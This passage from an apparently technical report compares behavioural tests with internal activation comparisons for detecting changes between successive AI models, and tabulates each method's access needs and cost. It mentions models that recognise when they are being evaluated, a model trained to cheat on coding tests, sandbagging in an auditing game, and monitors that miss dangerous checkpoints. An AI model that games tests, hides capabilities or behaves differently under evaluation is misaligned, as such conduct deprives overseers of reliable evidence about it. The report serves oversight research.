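A language model comparing paired answers should also be able to find flattery, since it affects many answers and is visible in the text. To test both claims, OpenAI could have reviewers compare the versions before and after the update, and include a harmless update as a decoy, without telling them which was which. Some reviewers would see only the answers and others only the internal differences.

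### Where the two kinds of evidence agree and differ

In two well-documented cases, behavioral tests and internal comparison detected the same change. One is evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, where the model mentioned tests more often and the related latents became more active. The other is narrow training on harmful advice. In such cases, internal comparison mainly helps to explain or test a change that developers already know about.

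It is harder to show that only internal comparison can detect a difference, because a behavioral test that researchers didn't run might also have found it. In the GPT-4o model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tests, the toxic persona latent revealed a problem that their main misalignment test missed, but other behavioral tests also found it. The copyright-refusal latent in GPT-OSS-20B led researchers to a difference that they could have found by asking the model for song lyrics, if they had thought to do so.

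Opus 4.6 is a less certain example. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content became much more active over training on many kinds of test, but in behavioral audits the model made fewer unprompted spiritual remarks than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. These results don't contradict each other, because the first is measured against an early checkpoint and the second against an older model. However, the latent's increased activity has no known effect on behavior.

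Sometimes only behavioral tests find a problem. Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space monitor, for example, missed every dangerous checkpoint of a model larger than those it was trained on. It can also overlook misalignment that a successor inherits from its predecessor. A behavioral comparison of the two models might also show no change, but testing the successor on its own could still find the misalignment.

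A change that both behavioral tests and internal comparison miss can be discovered only if someone planted it or it later causes harm. The sandbagging game comes closest to a documented example, though its auditors had to classify models, not compare a successor with its predecessor. The hidden gender assumption in Gemma isn't an example, because Kempf and colleagues did not try an internal comparison.

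### Access and cost

The table lists what each method needs. The amounts come from the experiments described in this report, and larger models would need more computation per token.

| Method | Access to both models | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing paired answers | Permission to send prompts | 1,000 answers from each model, one language-model call per pair, and a judge for 500 further pairs |
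| Diff Mining | Scores for all possible next tokens, and the same tokenizer | About 30,000 tokens through each model |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations, and a successor fine-tuned from the predecessor | About 50,000 tokens through each model, plus steered answers |
| One SAE for several checkpoints | Activations from checkpoints of one training run | Training an SAE once, then reading the latents that changed most |
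| Suppressing a direction | The ability to change activations while a model runs | Repeating every behavioral test for each direction and each random control |
| Crosscoder for different architectures | Activations | About four GPU-days for models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, then a review of thousands of latents |

The first two methods take so little computation that a developer could run them on every checkpoint. Diff Mining does not even require the models to write answers. Suppression requires running each test 24 more times, once for each of 14 directions and ten random controls, but it can show whether good behavior on a test depends on recognizing the test, which reading ordinary answers cannot.

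Outside auditors usually have fewer options than developers. With an ordinary account, they can collect answers from both models, as Kempf and colleagues did with Gemini. Diff Mining requires the complete list of scores, and the internal methods require the weights or a developer willing to run the analysis. When Anthropic reports that it inspected the most-changed latents in Opus 4.6 and found nothing particularly concerning, readers without that access can't check which latents it didn't inspect.
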